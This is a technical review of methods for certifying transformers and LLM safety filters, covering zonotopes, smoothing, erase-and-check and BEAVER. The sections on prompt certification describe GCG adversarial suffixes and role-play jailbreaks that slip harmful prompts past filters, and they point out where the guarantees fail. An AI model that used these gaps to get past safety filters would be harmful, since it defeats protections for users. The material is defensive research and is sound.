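For each sentence, the true safe radius lies between the radius certified by linear bounds and the distance to a replacement word that changes the model's answer. As layers are added, that distance barely changes, while the certified radius falls to about a seventh of its original value. Most of the fall is probably due to looser bounds rather than more fragile networks, although vectors that match no word might change the answer at shorter distances. The averages come from only ten sentences per model. When two words could change at once, in tests on shorter sentences, the certified radius for three layers was 0.035, about half the figure for one word.

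### Zonotopes

Some verifiers carry a whole set of possible vectors forwards through the network instead of separate upper and lower formulas. The usual choice is a zonotope, a set of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with every β between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each β is a symbol for one source of uncertainty. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes how the verifier represents the permitted inputs as a zonotope, passes it through every layer, and checks that the final zonotope does not overlap the unsafe outputs. Linear layers cause no error because they only change c and the g's. At a nonlinear step, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the approximation error (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026).

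In the worked example, q = 2 + β₁ and k = 0.5 + 1.5β₂, so

qk = 1 + 0.5β₁ + 3β₂ + 1.5β₁β₂.

The last term is not linear, so the verifier replaces β₁β₂, which lies between −1 and 1, with a new symbol, β₃, that has the same range. At the midpoint, where β₁ and β₂ are zero, the product then ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, as it did with the planes. The upper limit of this zonotope is the average of the two upper planes.

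Zonotopes give tighter bounds when q and k share a source of uncertainty, as they often do when both depend on the same altered word. If k = 0.5 + 1.5β₁ instead, the nonlinear term is 1.5β₁². A square cannot be negative, so the term lies between 0 and 1.5, and the verifier has to cover a range only half as wide.

An ordinary zonotope lets every symbol vary independently, so it describes a box well but a ball badly. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which can also limit a group of symbols jointly and so represent the ball itself. Later researchers who compared its verifier with the backward method of Shi and colleagues considered the verifier notably faster, but no better at certifying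 large radii.

### Choosing between the planes

Two teams have recently improved on always using the same plane. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, noticed that any mixture of the two upper planes is also a valid upper plane:

qk ≤ (1 − α)(2q + k − 2) + α(−q + 3k + 3), for any α from 0 to 1.

Every mixture has the same average error, 1.5, but a proof depends on the error at the input that comes closest to changing the answer. If that input puts q and k near the corner (3, −1), the second plane is almost exact and the first is off by nearly 6. Because this input isn't known in advance, the verifier gives each product its own α and adjusts them all by gradient steps to raise the proven margin, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds. The team also tried curved bounds, which have an average error of 1 in this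 example, and took adjustable tangent planes from them, but mixing the two original planes worked better in most of the tests.

The tests used sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and 50 or 60 tasks per model, each with one altered word. For the three-layer Yelp model, mixing planes raised the average certified radius from 0.130 to 0.142 in straight-line distance and gave the best result on 58 of 60 tasks. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the baseline. In the reported results, the new bounds certified a larger radius than the baseline in more than 85 percent of cases. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that the approach verifies 85 percent of the instances that existing methods cannot. The gains were often small, with average radii rising by between 0.3 and 10 percent, depending on the model and the distance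 measure.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, reached the same mixtures by another route. At each point the best available limit is the lower of the two upper planes. Calling them a and b, their method, BuFFeT, writes this limit as

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If a is lower, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is a. If b is lower, the formula subtracts the difference and leaves b. In the example, this would cut the average error from 1.5 to 0.5. But the formula describes a bent surface rather than a plane, and the number of flat pieces would grow exponentially as the verifier carried it through the network. BuFFeT therefore applies the standard relaxation, which replaces ReLU(z) with the line αz. The limit becomes a − α(a − b), or (1 − α)a + αb.

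Writing the choice as a ReLU lets the verifier use existing methods for choosing α. The fast version of BuFFeT uses a rule from classical verifiers that sets α to 1 if the ReLU's input reaches further above zero than below it, and to 0 if it reaches further below. In the example, a − b = 3q − 2k − 5, which ranges from −6 to 6, so the rule doesn't determine α. The same tie occurs for any ranges of q and k if the verifier calculates the limits with the published formula, so it is unclear why the fast version outperforms the baseline. The slower version searches for the best values of α with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks, and stops once it has a proof.

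Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 140 tasks each, allowing one word's vector to change in each task. Eight were sentiment classifiers with one, two, three or six layers and eight attention heads. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers and twelve heads. With one layer, both versions of BuFFeT did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the slower version certified radii on individual tasks up to 3.6 times as large as that method's, and the fast version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement on a single task was about 2.7 times. In a few cases the fast version did worse than the baseline, and in one case the slower version did too.

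Searching for the largest certified radius is slow. On the six-layer classifier of film reviews, it took an average of 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 with the fast version and 974 with the slower one. Across all the models, the slower version took between 34 and 97 times as long as the baseline. That ratio did not rise with depth, which is encouraging for larger models, but the baseline took almost 200 times as long on six layers as on one.

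A smaller experiment compares BuFFeT with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. On a three-layer model with a fixed radius, the softmax bounds raised the proven margin by 1.2 percent on average, BuFFeT by 0.5 percent, and the two together by 1.6 percent. The two methods reduce different errors, so they can be combined, but neither makes a large difference at this depth.

### The largest transformers so far

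A sound verifier can return some bound for a network of any size, as long as it supports the network's operations. Even interval bounds certified a three-layer network, though only at a radius below a billionth. In practice, a network is too large when the certified radius is too small to be useful or the calculation takes too long.

| Work | Largest transformer | Output | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
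| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, 4 heads | 2 classes | vectors of one or two words |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers, 4 heads | 2 classes | vectors of one or two words |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, 8 heads | 2 classes | vector of one word |
| Ladner and colleagues | 3 layers, 3 heads | 10 classes | all 3,072 values of an image |

The last row refers to the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, one with two layers and the other with three. They divide a small photograph into square patches and treat these much as a language model treats tokens. According to Ladner and colleagues, they have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Each of the 200 tasks allows every colour value to change by one step out of 255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. VGG-16, which the winning verifier handled in the same competition, has about 1,800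 times as many parameters.

The team that develops alpha-beta-CROWN also created the benchmark, and it reduced the number of layers and heads to make verification feasible. It also removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded or a basic linear method easily found a proof. A verifier's success rate on the remaining tasks is therefore useful for comparing tools, but it does not show how often such transformers are robust.

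Transformer layers also appear in a benchmark of image generators, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters. Only five inputs can vary in these networks, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces. By contrast, a single word's vector in one of the sentiment classifiers has hundreds of coordinates.

By comparison, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. The dimensions of the six-layer classifier tested with BuFFeT imply about 9 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, so GPT-3 is nearly 20,000 times as large as that classifier and more than two million times as large as the vision transformers. Developers of newer chat models often don't disclose their sizes.

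### What the verified models leave out

Most of the models in the table also lack full layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation to keep the numbers in a steady range. The division is hard to bound. For example, if a coordinate's deviation from the mean might lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the best safe lower line for its square is zero. If many coordinates are like this, the computed lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, and the bounds on the result of the division become enormous.

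Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalisation and kept the subtraction. In the one-layer Yelp model, the certified radius was then 48 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, compared with about 0.1 percent under full layer normalisation. Accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. BuFFeT's standard classifiers also leave out the division. The vision transformers instead use batch normalisation, which divides by a constant fixed after training, so the verifier can treat it as a linear step.

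These changes produce a different network, so a certificate for it does not apply to the original. They might still be acceptable if a developer could make them in a large language model without making its predictions much worse. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports removing all 25 layer normalisations from a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its loss in predicting text rose by 0.0087, which corresponds to about 0.9 percent less probability on the correct next token. That figure does not include the effect of an earlier change, which replaced softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax consists of linear pieces, so a solver can handle it much like a ReLU. It can also give a token a weight of exactly zero, and in the two-token example it would put all the weight on the second token. The published proofs for this model cover an extracted part of it on 1,280 prompts.

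Most transformer verifiers have targeted encoders, which read a whole text and classify it, but chat models are decoders, which generate text. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) certified the robustness of single-layer decoders by treating them as recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. Decoders also have far more outputs. A verifier compares two scores to certify a sentiment classifier, but for GPT-2 it has to show that one token's score stays above those of 50,256 others.

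*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to compute such bounds for the 12-layer version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method uses derivatives at the original prompt to calculate how the output scores change with the input, then builds a zonotope from the result, rather than enclosing each operation in turn. This would take too much computation for the whole vocabulary, so the method does it only for a small group of leading tokens and applies a cruder bound to the rest.

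In one reported comparison on 50 samples, the method agreed with the reference result on 25 and produced no false certificates. It was too cautious on the other 25, where the predicted token stayed ahead of the leading rivals but the cruder bound could not rule out the rest of the vocabulary. The guarantee depends on an added error term, because derivatives describe a curved function exactly only at the point where they are calculated. That term must cover all the curvature nearby, and 50 samples without a false certificate cannot establish that it always does. Even a valid certificate covers only one predicted token, for small changes around one prompt.

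## Can a certificate cover changes to the words of a prompt?

The verifiers in the previous section cover small changes to a word's vector. Someone trying to get past a safety filter changes the text, by swapping words, adding some or rewriting the whole request. Researchers can certify a model against swapped and added words, but only under conditions that limit the certificates' value against real attacks. No certificate covers rewriting in general, because nobody can list every sentence with the same meaning.

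### What counts as a small change

A certificate for text depends on the choice of perturbation set. The table compares some options for a 20-word prompt, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Permitted change | Number of versions | Changes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's vector moves within a small ball | infinitely many vectors, few of which match any text | many synonyms, added or removed words |
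| Each word has five options, counting the original | 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³ | added, removed or reordered words |
| Any of the words disappear | 2²⁰, or about a million | replaced or added words |
| Any 20 tokens follow the prompt | about 10⁹⁴ | changes to the original words |
| Any paraphrase | no definite number | depends on who writes the paraphrases |

With five options at each of 20 positions, a prompt has 9.5 × 10¹³ possible versions, and checking them at a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years. A verifier can instead enclose the vectors of the five options at each position in a box and propagate all 20 boxes through the network. Every combination of options lies inside the boxes, so one proof covers them all. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists several studies that do this with interval bounds, on networks of about 100,000 parameters trained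 to keep the bounds tight. The boxes also contain vectors that match none of the options, so the proof can fail even when every sentence is safe.

Some edits change the correct answer. Replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "no" to the medical query "pain when straightening knee" changes what the patient reports. Casadio and colleagues therefore left negation out of their edits to medical queries but kept it for questions about whether the user is talking to a chatbot, because "are you not a chatbot?" is still the same question.

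### Regions with almost no sentences in them

There is no complete list of a sentence's paraphrases, so researchers often represent them by a region of vectors. A separate transformer turns each sentence into one vector, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together, and a small classifier then classifies that vector. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same class to every vector in a region around the sentence's vector.

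As with single words, almost every vector in such a region corresponds to no text, because there are only finitely many texts of any given length. These extra vectors don't invalidate a successful proof, but a region small enough for a proof may contain no sentence except the one at its centre. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

They measured it on two collections of sentences. One contains variations on "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot should recognise so that it can disclose that it isn't human. The other contains medical questions, which a chatbot might need to avoid answering. The researchers drew a 30-dimensional cube around each relevant training sentence and generated new sentences through automatic edits, such as typos, deleted words and changed tenses. They then counted how many of the new sentences fell inside any of the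 cubes. These are the results for the robot questions:

| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | New sentences inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, each coordinate ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Cube, each coordinate ±0.05 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Box around edited versions of the sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% |

The larger cubes are ten times as wide as the smaller ones, so in 30 dimensions their volume is 10³⁰ times as large. On the medical questions, the verifier verified 97.9 percent of the small cubes, which contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, had warned that this kind of verification may give no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy.

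The boxes in the last row are just large enough to hold a sentence and six edited versions of it. They have about the same volume as the larger cubes but fit the sentences better, because each box is narrow in directions where the edits barely move the vector. A complete verifier, Marabou, raised the proportion of boxes proved from 1.8 to 11.7 percent. But the 47.7 percent in the table counts all the boxes, including the large majority that neither verifier could prove. The new sentences also came from the same kinds of automatic edit that shaped the boxes, so a person's rewording could easily land outside them.

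Sentences with different meanings can also have nearby vectors. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chat model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the rephrasing's vector lies in the region verified for the original, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify the rephrasing.

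### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees without any analysis of a network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. The method turns an existing classifier into a new one that decides by vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g as

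g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + e) = c ),

where e is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. In other words, g returns the class that f would choose most often if it saw many noisy copies of x.

Suppose f gives the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps the same answer for every input within straight-line distance

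R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning class loses votes. It loses the most when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the attacker's move, which leaves it with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces the share from 99 percent to 91 percent at worst, and the share cannot fall to 50 percent until the distance reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the real classifier might be this worst case.

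Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. The resulting certificate is statistical, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large for a given input. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same class, the certified radius would be about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example.

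They applied this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at a time when no other certified method worked on it. The smoothed classifier was correct and certifiably robust at radius 0.5 on 49 percent of the test images. At radius 3 this fell to 12 percent, and the heavier noise required reduced ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer has to deploy the voting procedure to benefit from it.

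### Random substitutions and hidden words

Adding this kind of noise to word vectors would certify a ball around them, but the certificate would still have the embedding gap described above. Versions of smoothing for text randomly change the words instead. Their guarantees depend on how often two prompts turn into the same altered text, because the classifier's votes on the two prompts must be similar if this happens often.

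SAFER, a method from 2020, uses predefined sets of synonyms. For each vote, it replaces every word with a random member of that word's set. Suppose each set has five words, and the sets for the original word and the attacker's substitute share four. After one substitution, the random versions of the old and new prompts overlap by 80 percent, so the winning class loses at most 20 percentage points. After three substitutions, the overlap is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, so the class loses at most 48.8 points. If it started with 99 percent of the votes, it still has at least 50.2 percent, so the certificate covers any three such substitutions but not four.

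If all five synonyms have the same set, the overlap is complete and the certificate covers all 9.5 × 10¹³ versions of a 20-word prompt at once. But the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer whichever synonym the prompt uses, even where the difference matters, as it may if "good" and "best" are in the same set.

Masking works without a list of synonyms. For each vote, the method hides most of the words at random and the classifier judges the text from what remains. If the attacker changes d of n words and only m words stay visible, the chance that all the changed words are hidden is

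C(n − d, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Whenever all of them are hidden, the masked versions of the original and the altered prompt are identical. For a 20-word prompt with two words visible and five changed, the chance is 105/190, or 55 percent. The winning class can therefore lose at most 45 percentage points, and a class that starts with 99 percent keeps its majority whatever the five new words are.

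But few classifiers could reach 99 percent from two words. With five words visible, the same calculation covers only two changed words, and with ten visible it covers none. Masking therefore works best when many parts of a text point to the same answer, as in a long film review. It works poorly on short requests, because a single word can decide whether they are harmful. It also assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding or removing any. RS-Del, a related method from 2023, randomly deletes parts of the input, so it can also certify against insertions and deletions. It was tested on malware detection.

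Casadio and colleagues list six studies from 2020 to 2023 that applied smoothing to text. Most used transformers with around 100 million parameters. The largest model, Alpaca, has several billion, which makes it far too large for bound propagation, but all six studies used their models to classify text, with between 5,000 and 30,050 random samples.

A chat model rarely writes the same answer twice, so generated answers need an extra step before the system can take a majority vote. A judge, such as a guardrail classifier, can label each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system can count the labels. Certifying one prompt with 5,000 sampled answers of 500 tokens each would take 2.5 million tokens. The certificate would cover the most common label across altered prompts, and the system would still need a rule for choosing which answer to show.

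### Erasing what an attacker added

Smoothing is meant to protect every decision in both directions. A safety filter needs less, because an attacker wants a harmful prompt to look safe and has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry in a method called erase-and-check.

Erase-and-check was a response to attacks that add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. An automated search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) finds such strings, and some of the 20-token suffixes it found worked on several chat models of the time. Erase-and-check removes tokens from the end of the input one at a time, up to a maximum of d, and runs a safety filter on the full input and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the input as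 harmful.

For example, take a harmful prompt of four tokens, A B C D, to which an attacker has added X Y. With d = 3, the filter checks A B C D X Y, then A B C D X, then A B C D, then A B C. The third version is the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, the attack fails, whichever tokens X and Y are. The same reasoning applies to every suffix α of at most d tokens, so

P(erase-and-check flags prompt + α) ≥ P(the filter flags the prompt).

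With d = 20, 21 checks cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes. Obtaining the certificate doesn't require finding or simulating an attack. The filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts is also its guaranteed detection rate under attack.

The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For an input of 40 tokens and d = 20, covering one block of added tokens at any position takes up to 611 checks. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the method has to try every subset of up to 20 tokens, or about 620 billion checks. Using a small filter on short prompts, Kumar and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, they needed 0.3 seconds with at most two tokens and 28 seconds with at most six.

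More checks also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on a safe prompt had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly flag about 2 percent of safe prompts and 611 checks about 46 percent. Real checks on overlapping texts are far from independent, but some shortened texts change meaning, which can still cause false alarms. For example, removing "not" from "explain how not to commit tax fraud" turns a safe request into a harmful one.

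Kumar and colleagues tried two filters: Llama 2, a chat model from 2023 that they instructed to label each prompt as harmful or not, and DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned for the task. They included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training examples to reduce false alarms. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, Llama 2 let through 97 percent of safe prompts and DistilBERT 98 percent. When the method had to cover blocks at any position, Llama 2 raised more false alarms, while DistilBERT still let through 98 percent of safe prompts.

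Llama 2 detected 92 percent of 520 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection, and DistilBERT detected all 120 that the researchers had kept out of its training. These are also the certified rates. When DistilBERT was used without erasing, the GCG search found 20-token suffixes that got every harmful test prompt past it.

However, the guarantee covers only harmful prompts that the filter catches in their original form. The 8 percent that Llama 2 missed have no protection, since an attacker can send them unchanged. DistilBERT caught all 120 prompts, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That bound applies only to prompts like those in AdvBench, which are short and blunt, averaging about 16 tokens. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording is a new prompt, and the theorem does not imply that the filter will catch it.

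The original tokens must also appear in the input in their original order. If an attacker replaces one of them, the original prompt is no longer among the versions checked. Long role-play jailbreaks can add far more than 20 tokens. Within these limits, the certificate covers text that an attacker could type, unlike a certificate for a region of vectors.

Kumar and colleagues also compared erase-and-check with a smoothing method that erases the same suffixes but flags a prompt only if a majority of the versions look harmful. With d = 20, the majority rule cannot certify a suffix of more than ten tokens, whereas erase-and-check covers all 20 because it flags the prompt if any version looks harmful. They built faster variants of erase-and-check that check only some of the shortened texts. One tested a random 30 percent and caught more than 90 percent of the GCG attacks, but it has no certificate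 because it may skip the original prompt.

### Verifying a classifier of sentence vectors

Erase-and-check takes the filter's accuracy as given, and two groups have tried to verify filters themselves. Casadio and colleagues created the safeNLP benchmark for the VNN-COMP competition from the robot and medical questions. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, which a small network with 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters then classifies. Each of the two topics has its own network. The specification requires the network to recognise every vector in a box around a sentence and its edited versions. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which stays fixed.

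This makes the verification problem easy by current standards. According to Ladner and colleagues, two tools settled all 1,080 tasks in 2026, with a limit of 20 seconds per task. The tools proved 418 of the specifications and found counterexamples to the other 662. The networks failed on 61 percent of the boxes even though their developers had trained them against attacks inside boxes of this kind.

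The network will recognise any sentence whose vector falls inside one of the 418 proved boxes. But users can't tell whether a new sentence qualifies without computing its vector, and at that point they could run the classifier on it instead. Counterexamples are equally hard to interpret, because each is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces it.

### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

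Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied a similar idea to larger guardrail classifiers. They trained three, built on BERT (a 2018 language model that reads text without generating it), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses the whole input into one vector x and calculates a harm score from it:

f(x) = σ(w · x + b).

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry loss, not a noise level, and w and b are learned numbers. The classifier flags the input if the score is above a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues verify only this final calculation. They run known harmful prompts through the transformer, collect the resulting vectors and draw a box around them. If every coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible value inside σ is the interval bound for a weighted sum:

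z_min = b + the sum over i of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).

Because σ always rises with its input, the classifier flags every vector in the box exactly when σ(z_min) is above τ. Checking this takes one pass through the coordinates and is exact.

A box can fail this test even if the classifier flags every prompt used to draw it. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5, the classifier flags two harmful prompts with vectors (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2), because both have w · x = 1 and a score of 0.73. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (0.5, 2), where w · x = −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to follow the main directions of the data. Here, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two points, where every score is 0.73, so it passes.

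No arrangement of boxes passed for any of the three classifiers with 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech. The researchers tried a single box and several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. They also tried a threshold that balanced missed harms against false alarms, and one that caught all 100 harmful prompts in a small test set. The second threshold was lower, except for the Llama classifier, where the two were the same.

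Some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes cause this failure on their own. The lowest scores among them were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below even the lower thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. Any box that contains such a prompt must fail. Kezins and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures are real and don't just come from empty corners of the boxes. It also means that running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have exposed the problem. Removing the missed prompts and repeating the test would show whether verification can find failures that ordinary testing does not.

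For Llama, the largest model, even a successful proof would have covered few harmful prompts. In a separate check on 100 held-out harmful prompts, Llama's single box contained only 23 percent, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised this to at most 28 percent. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers, but its vectors for harmful prompts were too spread out for a box to describe them well.

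The researchers also tried a probabilistic version. They modeled the harmful vectors as a mixture of normal distributions, the bell-shaped curves used in smoothing. Since w · x + b is a weighted sum, each distribution in the mixture produces a one-dimensional normal distribution of values inside σ, and Φ gives the share above the threshold. For example, if the values have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, and the threshold τ = 0.5 corresponds to a value of 0, the classifier flags a share of Φ(2/1.5), or 91 percent. The table compares the coverage calculated this way with the detection rate that Kezins and colleagues measured on 100 harmful prompts.

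| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold | Measured detection, balanced threshold | Coverage, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The coverage is exact for the fitted distributions, but real prompts may not follow them. For BERT and Llama, coverage is 20 to 31 percentage points lower than the measured detection rate. At the lower threshold, BERT's coverage is 100 percent, but at least one known harmful prompt still scores below the threshold, and BERT flags 59 of 100 harmless test examples. The percentages describe random draws from a distribution, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

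The counterexamples for the guardrail classifiers are vectors, like those in safeNLP. Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible to turn one back into a prompt, because the vector compresses the transformer's entire input. An attacker with access to the model could search for a prompt whose vector comes close, but there may be none. A proof that settles this would have to include the transformer that produces the vectors. The Llama classifier's transformer has 8 billion parameters, nearly 900 times as many as the six-layer sentiment classifier in the previous section.

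## What can be proved about the answers a model generates?

A guardrail classifier returns one decision for each prompt, so a certificate can promise that the decision stays the same. Because a chat model draws its answers at random, a verifier can instead try to limit how often it produces a bad one. For a fixed prompt x, a policy π and an oracle that accepts or rejects each complete answer, the failure probability is

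p = the sum of π(y | x) over every answer y that the oracle rejects.

Tuning on human preferences usually makes p small but not zero. There are too many possible answers to calculate p exactly, so researchers either prove upper and lower bounds on it or estimate it.

### Counting failures in a sample

A tester can sample n answers to the prompt, count the failures and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934. The tester first chooses an error rate α, such as 1 percent. If k answers fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α/2. The lower limit is the value at which k or more would occur with probability α/2. The true p lies outside the interval in at most a share α of such tests. With no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

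1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

If a tester samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and none fail, the upper limit on p, the probability that an answer fails, is 0.53 percent at 99 percent confidence. With four failures in 1,000, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 1.25 percent. To show that p is below one in a million, the tester needs about 5.3 million answers with no failures. At 500 tokens each, that is more than 2.6 billion tokens for one prompt.

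This method needs no access to the weights and works with any oracle, including a human rater. The work it takes grows only in proportion to the length of the answers. But its statistical certificate covers only one prompt and one way of sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied it to one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. The lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer stays at zero until one turns up, so a sample without any can't show that a model is dangerous.

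### Adding up exact probabilities

Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the exact probability of each answer, which sampling does not use. Suppose a verifier has found answers with a total probability of 0.7 that satisfy the oracle and others with a total of 0.2 that violate it, leaving 0.1 unresolved. The probability of a satisfying answer, P = 1 − p, must then lie in [0.7, 0.8]. These bounds are deterministic, so they need no confidence level.

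*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a branch-and-bound verifier for language models. It builds a tree of partial answers, starting from the empty one. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved answer in the tree. If that answer is complete, BEAVER runs the oracle on it and adds its probability to the satisfying or the violating total. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs the network once (a forward pass) and adds a branch for every possible next token. It stops when no unresolved answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes.

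In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the oracle rejects any command containing "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12 and other options the remaining 0.13. Expanding "ls" splits its 0.60 into "ls -la" (0.36), "ls" as a finished answer (0.18) and "ls -R" (0.06). After one more pass, the probability that the finished answer is "ls -la" is 0.30. The oracle accepts both finished commands, which raises the lower limit to 0.48 (0.18 + 0.30).

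BEAVER continues until every unresolved entry is below the tolerance of 0.08. By then it has accepted another command, which has probability 0.10, and rejected one that deletes a folder, which has probability 0.09. After eight forward passes, P lies in [0.58, 0.91]. No later token can remove "rm" from a command, so the verifier could have rejected that whole branch as soon as "rm" appeared. Rejecting branches this early for both "rm" and "chmod", another forbidden string, would have saved three passes and lowered the upper limit to 0.83.

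The limits hold at every step because every possible answer is either in the tree as a complete answer or continues exactly one unresolved branch, so the probabilities of all the end points add up to 1. Wadhwa and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance in fewer forward passes than BEAVER, because any such method must expand every partial answer whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

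### How BEAVER performed

The November 2026 version of the paper tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each task. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke a bad answer. In the privacy task, the model has to complete a list of email addresses from Enron's leaked correspondence. In the code task, it continues a program from the point just before a line known to be insecure. In the toxicity task, it finishes a provocative sentence.

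BEAVER classified a prompt as risky if it proved that P was below 0.9, safe if it proved that P was at least 0.9, and open otherwise. A "safe" prompt can therefore produce a violating answer up to 10 percent of the time. The table adds up the verdicts for all five models, 1,500 per task.

| Task | What the oracle rejects | Longest answer | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | any of 3,294 listed addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
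| Code security | code that matches a rule for insecure patterns | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | text that a classifier scores 0.5 or higher | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

The models differed most on toxicity. Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 of the 300 prompts and Qwen3-4B on 54. On code, Gemma-3-12B was risky on 117 prompts and Qwen3-4B on 103, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

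As a baseline, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled answers and added the exact probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating total. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this baseline on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy the two were about equal, though the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes. The baseline's totals grow slowly because a single 32-token answer usually has a very small probability, whereas BEAVER can reject every answer that starts with a given text once that text is toxic.

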